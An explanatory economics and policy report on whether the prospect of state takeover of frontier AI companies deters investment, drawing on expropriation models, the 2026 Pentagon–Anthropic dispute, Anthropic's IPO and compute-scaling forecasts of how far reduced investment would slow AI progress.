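# Does underinvestment caused by the prospect of state takeover make AI safer or more dangerous?

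## What is the argument that fear of a takeover could make AI safer?

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models. Companies at or near that level are usually called frontier developers. They depend heavily on outside money. US private AI investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national access to frontier AI, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. The industry borrows far more than it earns, so these companies need investors to stay confident.

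The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that governments increasingly view AI as economically and strategically important. A government with this view may at some point want control of AI companies. From here on, *takeover* means any step that gives a state ownership or decisive control of an AI company. Investors who expect a takeover may invest less. Some people who think AI is moving too fast would welcome this because it would slow the technology down. Others expect underinvestment to make AI more dangerous.

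### How a state can take over an AI company

A dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic in early 2026 drew public attention to the subject. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* begins with that dispute and warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A state's control over a company need not match the size of its stake, and it can have control with no stake at all. The form of a takeover matters to investors mainly because it affects how much they lose.

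In the simplest form of takeover, the state seizes the company and compensates its owners. The US constitution requires "just compensation" for property that the government takes, and Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that expropriation would need Congress, while export controls and emergency economic powers would not. Owners can still lose a lot, because most of an AI company's value lies in models it has not built yet. A valuation on the day of seizure may undervalue those models, and people who bought shares for a payoff ten years away would bear the loss. Cole and English, in *Direct Investment*, make the general point that the costs of nationalization for foreign investors depend on whether the owners receive full compensation.

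Taking an equity stake is a milder form of state takeover. If the state buys a controlling stake at the market price, the sellers have no complaint, but the remaining shareholders might, because the new majority owner may care more about cheap military services than about profit. If the state demands new shares at a discount, perhaps in return for a licence or a contract, every existing shareholder ends up owning a smaller percentage of the company.

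The state can also compel production, deciding what a company makes while the owners keep their shares. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mention Title I of the 1950 Defense Production Act as one way for a US national AI project to bring in domestic developers. Title I lets the president make companies put government orders first. The government pays for these orders, but a data centre busy filling them cannot serve other customers, who might have paid more.

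Last, a state may announce step-in rights tied to a *capability trigger*, a level of model capability at which it may take control. The owners keep control until a model reaches that level, but they may then lose the model that would probably have made them rich.

Regulation can gradually become any of these. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, a web essay, brings up the Penn Central test, which US courts use to decide whether a rule is so harsh that it amounts to taking property. Courts consider the rule's economic impact, its interference with "investment-backed expectations" and the character of the government's action. If courts applied this test to AI companies, announcing in advance what would trigger an intervention might weaken the owners' claim, because someone who invested after the announcement could hardly say that the intervention surprised them. This is a legal guess that no court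 has had to settle for a frontier developer. If it is right, announcing the trigger early would lower the compensation that investors can count on.

### When does an investment still go ahead?

*Expropriation risk* is the chance, as investors see it, that a takeover leaves them with less than their asset is worth. It depends on the chance of a takeover, q, and the *compensation share*, c, which is the fraction of the asset's value that the state pays its owners.

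Take a project that costs I and is worth V to its owners if they keep it, with V already discounted to today's money. With probability 1 − q there is no takeover and they have V. With probability q there is one and they receive cV. The expected value is (1 − q)V + qcV, and investors who care only about the average outcome go ahead if

(1 − q(1 − c))V ≥ I.

Suppose I is 100 and V is 130. With no compensation, the project is worth (1 − q) × 130, which drops below 100 once q passes about 23%. With half compensation, the project still goes ahead at q = 40%, because it is worth (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) × 130 = 104.

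| Compensation share | Chance of takeover above which investment stops (I = 100, V = 130) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 77% or more | never |

As the bottom row shows, once compensation covers the original cost, which here means a share of 100/130, investors go ahead even if they are certain of a takeover. So talk of nationalization deters only investors who expect poor compensation.

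Fear of a takeover also deters some investors more than others. A project with V = 110 stops when the chance of an uncompensated takeover reaches 9%, while one with V = 300 continues until it reaches 67%. The fear therefore stops marginal projects first and has the least effect on investors who believe that advanced AI will be worth a fortune, who are presumably the ones funding the largest training runs.

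A capability trigger changes this, because it makes takeover most likely in the most valuable outcomes. Suppose the 130 is an average of two outcomes: an 80% chance of a middling product worth 50, and a 20% chance of a breakthrough worth 450. The state takes over only after a breakthrough and pays nothing. If investors think there is a one in three chance that the state would seize a breakthrough, their expected loss is 0.2 × 1/3 × 450 = 30, which reduces the project's expected value to 100. The overall chance of takeover is then only about 7%, whereas in the simple version, where takeover is equally likely in good and bad outcomes, the same reduction required a 23% chance. Anyone estimating the effect on AI investment therefore needs to know which outcomes the state would seize, because a single figure for q would be misleading.

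States can also counteract underinvestment by making entry cheap. Expropriation is more common in natural resources than in other sectors, yet countries prone to expropriate have a higher share of their foreign investment in resources. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) explains this with a model in which the government sells mineral rights cheaply to make up for the political risk. In the terms used here, the government lowers I. With q at 40% and no compensation, the example project is worth 78 to investors, so they still build it if cheap land, cheap power or a loan guarantee brings their cost down to 78. A government that alarms AI investors while also subsidizing their data centres may leave investment roughly where it was.

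*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) explains why investors might trust a state that could take everything, even though international contracts are practically impossible to enforce. The state has a short-term incentive to seize investments and a long-term incentive to keep investors coming, and an agreement can hold without a court if the long-term gains are big enough. In models of this family, the threat of seizure can reduce investment below what enforceable contracts would bring, even if no seizure ever happens.

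The reasoning doesn't fit frontier AI well because it relies on the state wanting investors back next year. If officials came to believe that one model would settle the balance of power, they would care much less about future investors, and their promise to leave owners alone would be least credible when the model was most valuable.

### Why underinvestment might be good for everyone else

*Underinvestment* here means investment below what owners would choose if they expected to keep the returns. Investment below that level may still be higher than what is best for society.

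Fear of a takeover could make AI safer because developers do not bear all the harm their projects may cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to spend on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose the example project also imposes an expected harm of 50 on outsiders. Its owners still expect a profit of 30 (130 − 100), but society as a whole expects a loss of 20 (130 − 100 − 50). If fear of an uncompensated takeover stops the project, society avoids that loss, although the owners forgo their profit.

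Economists call this pattern the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. When one condition for an efficient economy fails and nobody can fix it, meeting all the others may no longer be desirable. Secure property rights are normally one of those conditions. But if developers do not pay for the risks they impose on others, and no government makes them pay, somewhat insecure property rights could offset part of the resulting overinvestment.

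Fear of takeover could make AI safer, but it can also stop projects that would benefit society. If the harm to outsiders were 10 instead of 50, the project would be worth 20 to society, yet the same fear would still stop it. A tax equal to the harm, which is the textbook remedy, would stop the project when the harm is 50 and allow it when the harm is 10. Whether fear of takeover stops a project depends instead on profit margins and the government's appetite for takeover. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models safety in an AI race, reviews earlier work in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can go too far and cut innovation more than is good. Fear of takeover can also cut innovation too much, and unlike a tax, it has no rate that anyone sets.

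The second-best argument can also support the opposite conclusion. AI developers do not capture all the benefits they create. For example, a cheap model that helps a doctor or a programmer may be worth much more to them than they pay for it. If those uncaptured benefits are larger than the risks developers impose on outsiders, private investment is already too low and fear of takeover makes the shortfall worse. Similarly, a standard warning about pollution taxes is that a polluting monopolist may already produce too little, so taxing its pollution can do net harm. The case for a brake on investment therefore rests on a judgement that the risks to outsiders exceed the uncaptured benefits. Only people who take human extinction from AI seriously will find that judgement easy to accept.

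### The four premises

Searches of the web and preprint archives found no author who makes the whole argument, so this section has to assemble it from parts. The closest proposal, Bostrom's (2025) *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, aims instead to reduce the risk of expropriation. It proposes that corporations with shareholders all over the world should develop artificial general intelligence. Governments would promise not to nationalize these companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell, and the companies would spread their data centres over several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom's reasons concern wide ownership, less hostility between rival states and the strength of existing property law. The host government could still slow AI development directly, by halting work on more advanced models until they meet safety and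 security standards.

Put together, the argument that fear of takeover makes AI safer has four premises:

1. The prospect of a takeover cuts investment in frontier AI.
2. Less investment slows the frontier.
3. A slower frontier is safer.
4. Neither displacement nor cuts in safety and security undo the gain.

All four have to hold. The claim that investors avoid expropriation risk has general support. *The Politics of FDI Expropriation* finds that countries with high investment risk typically receive little foreign investment. But such risk is generally higher in politically unstable economies, which may deter investors for other reasons too, and those economies are very different from a Californian company whose shares are in high demand. It looks plausible that less money would slow development, since the developers rely heavily on outside capital, but how much it would slow is a separate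 question.

Any safety gained from the fear of a takeover comes before the state acts, and an actual takeover may quickly undo it. In the national project that Barnett and Scher describe, the US government takes increasingly direct control of AI development and then accelerates it. They consider this very dangerous because rushing leaves little time for caution. They also note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program each took about half a percent of GDP in their peak years, which would be about $150 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion.

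In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) deny that making AI development safer necessarily means slowing it down, and they argue for policies that would reduce risk without much effect on innovation. This is compatible with the premise that slower development is safer, since slowing down could still help even if other things help as well. But it casts doubt on the need for something as crude as a slowdown caused by fear of a takeover, if other policies could make AI just as safe with less effect on innovation.

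Critics mostly dispute the last premise, for three reasons. First, money that leaves one country's AI companies may fund the same work in another. Second, if the most careful developers are also the most exposed to takeover, less careful rivals will gain ground on them. Third, a company short of money may cut spending on testing its models and protecting them from theft before it cuts spending on making them more capable.

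## Has the prospect of takeover reduced investment in AI so far?

The first premise, that the prospect of takeover cuts investment, is the easiest of the four to compare with recent events. If it is right, some sign of it should have appeared in 2026, when US officials threatened to make one frontier developer work for the military on their terms, and politicians on both the left and right supported public stakes in AI companies. Instead, the threatened developer held the largest share sale on record.

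### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a $200 million contract with the Department of War and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports.

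The department threatened consequences. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* listed the likely ones: cancelling the contract, using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply, or designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously kept for foreign companies such as Huawei. Using the Defense Production Act would have been a takeover in the sense used here, because the state would have decided what Anthropic made.

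The department chose to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The formal designation in March was much narrower, covering only the use of Claude in work for the department. It was still the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

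The difference between the announcement and the formal letter mattered a great deal to investors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, argues that the version Hegseth announced had no legal basis, but would have been an attempt to push Anthropic off the major cloud providers and make many of its largest shareholders sell. Owners could have lost nearly everything without the state acquiring any shares.

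Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. A California judge suspended one designation on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief, and set it aside on 27 August. The judge held that the statute behind that designation, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, does not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith.

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the judges the designation would probably affect its revenue and investors. The judges gave more weight to the military's needs in wartime than to what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in MeriTalk).

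On 25 September the same court upheld this designation by two votes to one. The majority held that when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, it "manipulates" the product in the law's sense, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforces terms officials dislike. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

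In a separate clash with Anthropic in June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked whether investors had accounted for the government's ability to switch off the company's main product overnight. Neither the order nor the designation was a takeover, since Anthropic's owners and managers stayed in charge. But they showed investors that the government could hurt an AI company quickly without buying it.

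### Proposals for public ownership

By early June, the idea of state stakes in AI companies had supporters on both the left and the right. According to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that a public fund hold 50% of each of the big AI companies, and Trump responded that he had been considering government investment in AI companies for over a year. Trump added that a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies, including with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, about giving up shares voluntarily. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting the government get a 5% stake in each leading company.

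These proposals would have very different effects on investors. The example project from the previous section costs 100 and is worth 130 to its owners. If the state took half the shares and paid nothing, the owners' share would be worth 65, less than the project's cost, so they would not build it. If the state took 5%, their share would be worth 123.5 and they would go ahead. A levy on existing shares mostly hurts people who have already invested, and it deters new investment only if investors think the state will take more later.

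Others wanted the state to own the companies outright. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) proposed this in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Under their plan, the government would turn both companies into public laboratories if they failed financially, without a generous payout to investors. This is nearly the reverse of a capability trigger, because the state would step in when the companies were worth least. Investors would have little left to lose by then, so the proposal should deter them less than a plan to seize a breakthrough would.

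The opposition came mainly from defenders of free markets. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He expects officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and he prefers to address AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

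### Warnings that investors would take fright

Alexander predicted in February that the supply-chain threat would "rightly chill investment in the US" and make companies afraid to sign contracts with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said in remarks that thezvi quotes that any startup hoping to sell to the Department of War would now have to avoid Claude. This would affect investors indirectly, by reducing sales of Claude.

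After the June order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that this style of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. He also thought that anyone who invested in such powerful technology should have expected the government to take an interest. If investors did expect it, the share prices they agreed to already allowed for some of the risk, so each new threat would change prices less.

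thezvi condemned the designation as illegal but did not expect it to substantially affect Anthropic's cost of capital, noting that defence contracts brought in a tiny part of the company's revenue. Investors' behaviour over the following months fits this forecast better than Alexander's.

### What investors did

In May, two months after the designation, Anthropic raised its $65 billion private round. The D.C. Circuit later cited reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and treated this as a reason to doubt that the designation had done much damage. Other companies had no obvious trouble finding money either. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

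Planned capital spending stayed very high. By the time of its share sale, Anthropic had committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). About $70 billion was due within a year, and some of the commitments ran to 2045. A company that expected to lose control of its assets soon would have had reason to avoid such long contracts, though Anthropic may have had no other way to secure enough chips.

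On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October, soon after the government's court victory, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to about $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November. The estimates fell after news about the company's finances and the stock market, but the ruling had no visible effect on them.

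Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026) reports. That price valued the company at roughly $1.09 trillion based on shares already issued, or about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares it may have to issue later, such as to employees with stock options. It sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion and raised another $26 billion privately. Orders came to about six times the number of shares available, according to an analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

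The shares then swung wildly, as these prices from AskTraders' *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price* show.

| Date in November 2026 | Price per share |
|---|---|
| 18 (offer price) | $83.00 |
| 19 (first day's close) | $97.17 |
| 24 (close) | $81.91 |
| 25 (close) | $82.79 |
| 27 (close) | $91.88 |
| 30 (close) | $106.45 |

On 1 December they were trading at around $110. Infobae links the early drop to a sell-off in AI and chip shares, and the 27 November recovery to a rebound across the technology sector.

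The six-fold demand is weaker evidence of confidence than it looks. The Business Times notes that the shares on offer were only about 6% of the company, so scarcity alone could have pushed up the price. Google and Nvidia also each bought $10 billion of the private placement. Both profit when AI developers buy more computing, so they could recover part of their investment through sales even if a takeover later wiped out their shares.

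### What the prospectus tells buyers about seizure

A company selling shares to the public has to publish a prospectus that describes the risks. Anthropic's lists many, including rising computing costs, human extinction, and the possibility that the company's safety commitments could slow it down against rivals. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the prospectus may leave out the risk that the US government takes control of the company, and argues that the government might be able to do this cheaply.

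His argument starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. A government would owe about $200 million in compensation if it seized all of them, but only $102 million if it seized 51%, which would be enough for control. Taking control of Anthropic may cost even less relative to the company's value because of its voting structure. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, holds another that lets it appoint most of the board. A government that seized just these two shares would control Anthropic, and because neither carries any right to profits, it might owe far less than the company's full value.

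Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares but might struggle to claim compensation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and the prospectus warns that the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests. Porcaro admits that a court might be sceptical of such a seizure, that engineers might leave, and that it may not happen soon. But if he is right, investors cannot count on the constitutional promise of just compensation to cover their losses. They would own part of a state-run company and bear any losses its new managers caused.

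Porcaro's article appeared on 10 November, as Anthropic began marketing the shares, and the shares sold above the planned price range. Buyers may have thought a seizure too unlikely to worry about, or may never have considered it. They had other concerns. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, for instance, wanted a "much larger discount" because the founders kept so much control, according to The Business Times.

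### Why strong investment does not refute the premise

Testing the premise means comparing investment under threat with what investors would have paid without it, and nobody can observe the second amount. Suppose buyers saw a 10% chance of an uncompensated takeover. By the investment condition, this would cut the price they were willing to pay by 10%, so without the threat Anthropic could have charged about $92 a share instead of $83. Nobody could detect a $9 difference in a share price that ranged from $73.85 to $115.10 in its first two weeks. The D.C. Circuit's remark about the $900 billion valuation has the same weakness, since a valuation can rise sharply and still be lower than it would have been without the threat.

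Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which had no such fight with the Pentagon, does not settle the matter either. At the offer price, Anthropic's fully diluted value was about 18 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion. OpenAI's target of $1.25 trillion was 25 times the $50 billion of annualized revenue it had reported to investors, but only 18 times the $70 billion it expected by the end of the year. So Anthropic may or may not have sold at a discount, depending on which OpenAI revenue figure one uses. The two companies also differ in many ways besides their relations with the government. And because proposals such as Sanders's threaten both companies, comparing them cannot show whether fear has lowered the value of the whole industry.

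Investors may also have thought a takeover unlikely, or expected good compensation if it happened. Trump spoke of partnership, the talks with companies were about voluntary stakes, and Congress had not passed Sanders's plan. Investors do take specific political risks seriously, but talk of a federal takeover was much vaguer, which made the risk harder to estimate. By contrast, after Texas elected a governor who had promised a moratorium, analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that about 13 gigawatts of announced data-centre projects were at risk, according to The Business Times.

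Investors may have expected returns large enough to outweigh the risk. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when it reached $16.8 billion. In the earlier example, investors in a project worth three times its cost give up only when the chance of an uncompensated takeover reaches 67%. People who expect profits on that scale from Anthropic could take the threats seriously and still buy shares. The threat of takeover would first deter investment in projects that are barely profitable, such as a heavily indebted data centre or a small developer with no famous product. A record share sale by a market leader provides little evidence about those projects.

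The events of 2026 count against the stronger claim that talk of takeover is enough to cut off funding to the leading developers. Anthropic raised more than $170 billion between May and November despite vague threats, narrow penalties and proposals without majority support. To deter investment on that scale, investors would have to think takeover much more likely, or expect it to leave them with much less.

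### Could a state stake raise investment?

State involvement might even attract money, because investors who see the government buy into a company may conclude that it will not let the company fail. In the capability-trigger example, fear of losing a breakthrough reduced the project's expected value by 30. Suppose the state also promised to buy out the owners for 80 if they ended up with the middling product, which had an 80% chance and was worth only 50. The promise would add 0.8 × (80 − 50) = 24 to the expected value, offsetting most of the reduction. It would also encourage bigger gambles, because taxpayers would bear part of the losses. But the prospect of a rescue attracts investors only if they expect the state to rescue them as well as the company. Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, the laboratories would survive but the shareholders would not get the 80.

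The US government's stake in Intel did not scare investors off. The government took 10% of the chipmaker in August 2025, and by June 2026, Dolan reports, the share price had risen fivefold, turning a $10 billion investment into one worth $50 billion. Dolan leaves open whether stakes in AI companies would encourage or deter prospective shareholders.

Intel's case is weak evidence about how the prospect of takeover affects investment. Demand for chips was booming, so Intel's shares might have risen without the government. A 10% stake is also well short of a takeover, because it does not give the state decisive control. Intel was struggling in 2025, so its shareholders had good reason to welcome a rich new partner, whereas Anthropic had less need of one, with orders for six times as many shares as it was selling. Intel's success may even have made officials want larger stakes. Trump told Fortune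 in May that he "should have asked for more".

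## How much would lower investment slow frontier AI?

If the prospect of a state takeover frightened investors into spending less, the effect on frontier AI would depend on what developers buy with investors' money and how much those purchases improve their models. Most of the money buys *compute* (computing power), as Anthropic's large commitments to chips and data centres suggest. Developers use some of their compute to train new models and some to run experiments that lead to better training methods.

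### How compute affects what AI can do

Estimating the slowdown requires a measure of AI progress. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, uses the length of the tasks a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared people and AI models on 170 software and research tasks. A model's 50% *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

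Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They assume that a model's time horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, A:

Y = F(AC)

If researchers find a method that gets the same result with half the compute, A doubles. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers find such methods by running experiments, which take up compute of their own, E:

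dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate for A that is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

Now suppose a developer always divides its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, so that both grow at a rate g. The time horizon then grows at the rate

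ε(1 + λ/β)g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at fairly constant rates, which implies that ε was fairly constant too. If it remains so, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, and halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these numbers, ten times as much training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long if there were no new algorithms. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments would eventually make it about 7.7 times as long. So about half of the slowdown from a compute shortage would come from discoveries researchers didn't make, and the rest from smaller training runs.

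To check whether ε is constant, they looked at two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods, so differences in their horizons should come almost entirely from compute. If ε is constant, plotting log horizon against log compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. After allowing for different starting points, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation in 30 data points.

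The line flattened slightly for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which made poor use of the extra compute in the large ones. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The evidence is still limited, because it comes from only two model families and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests. They measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR normally would, and they do not consider the result decisive.

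### How long would the delay be?

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Compared with the trend, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

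These dates are already outdated because developers' spending plans have grown a lot since 2025 and progress has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the doubling time for time horizons at roughly four months and cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months.

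| Fall in compute growth | Time to go from a 16-hour to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 months |
| 10% | 15 months |
| 25% | 18 months |
| 50% | 27 months |

Counting from spring 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon around mid-2027 with no slowdown and around mid-2028 with compute growth halved. Both dates are earlier than 2029, the year Whitfill and colleagues forecast in 2025 for the case without a slowdown. A fall in investment big enough to halve compute growth would delay the one-month horizon by about a year, which is less than the error in that forecast.

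The faster pace also raises a problem for the model's assumption that the horizon's growth rate is strictly proportional to compute's growth rate. If doubling times fell from seven months to four, the horizon's growth rate rose by 75%, so compute's growth rate should have risen by 75% too. If it didn't, something besides compute has been speeding AI up, and a compute shortage might slow it by less than the table suggests.

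The table also assumes that fear of takeover lowers the growth rate of compute for as long as the fear lasts. A single scare might instead leave developers with less compute than they would have had, with growth then resuming at its old rate. The delay would then be the time they need to make up the lost compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025. At that rate, losing half of its compute would set a developer back by about 10.5 months, and losing a tenth by about seven weeks. Chips also get better each year, so the real delays would be shorter.

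Lower investment would also take time to slow frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five years. A cut in investment today would mostly affect models that are still years away. Developers could also keep their training runs growing fast for a year or two by moving compute from other uses, although running fewer experiments would probably mean fewer discoveries later. Investment could therefore already have fallen without a visible effect on the models on sale.

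Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow anyway, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. With these delays, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive in about 2035 instead of about 2030. Epoch AI also thinks investors will prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns on each step before paying for the next. Each step would give them a chance to reconsider the risk of state takeover.

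The premise that lower investment would slow frontier AI is weakest if something other than money limits developers. Anthropic suggests that the supply of chips or electricity might limit AI progress before anything else does. If developers are competing for a fixed number of chips, a small drop in investment will mainly lower the price of chips, and developers will train about as many models as before. Investment would have to fall a long way before chips went unsold.

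### What if AI does the research?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. They note that this rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. That possibility was easier to rule out in 2025 than it is now. If it happened, developers could make rapid progress with the chips they already had, even if investment fell.

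By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that by August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

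Some of this research is cheap. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) tried to use a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable performance in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it with about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

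OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports less complete automation. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If the researchers are right, agents can make up for a fairly large loss of compute.

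It is much harder to tell how far all this has sped up AI progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues' *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that existing data, mostly test scores, may not reflect how much research AI has automated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of letting AI systems rate AI-generated work. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) said that evaluators now thought Anthropic's pace had doubled.

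OpenAI's progress looks less dramatic on an index of AI capabilities than in its agents' success rates. On the company's internal version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, which created the index, puts the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but part of the difference may come from the different dates and methods.

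Using AI to do research does not free developers from needing money, because the AI runs on compute. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Anthropic expects that if AI took over research completely, the pace would depend on how much compute was available and how quickly the systems found ways to use it better. A developer without enough money for chips would then also have too few AI researchers.

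In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model, giving labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33. Halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, if hiring continues at its old pace. A company that could not raise money for chips would probably hire fewer people too, which would bring the effect back towards 50%.

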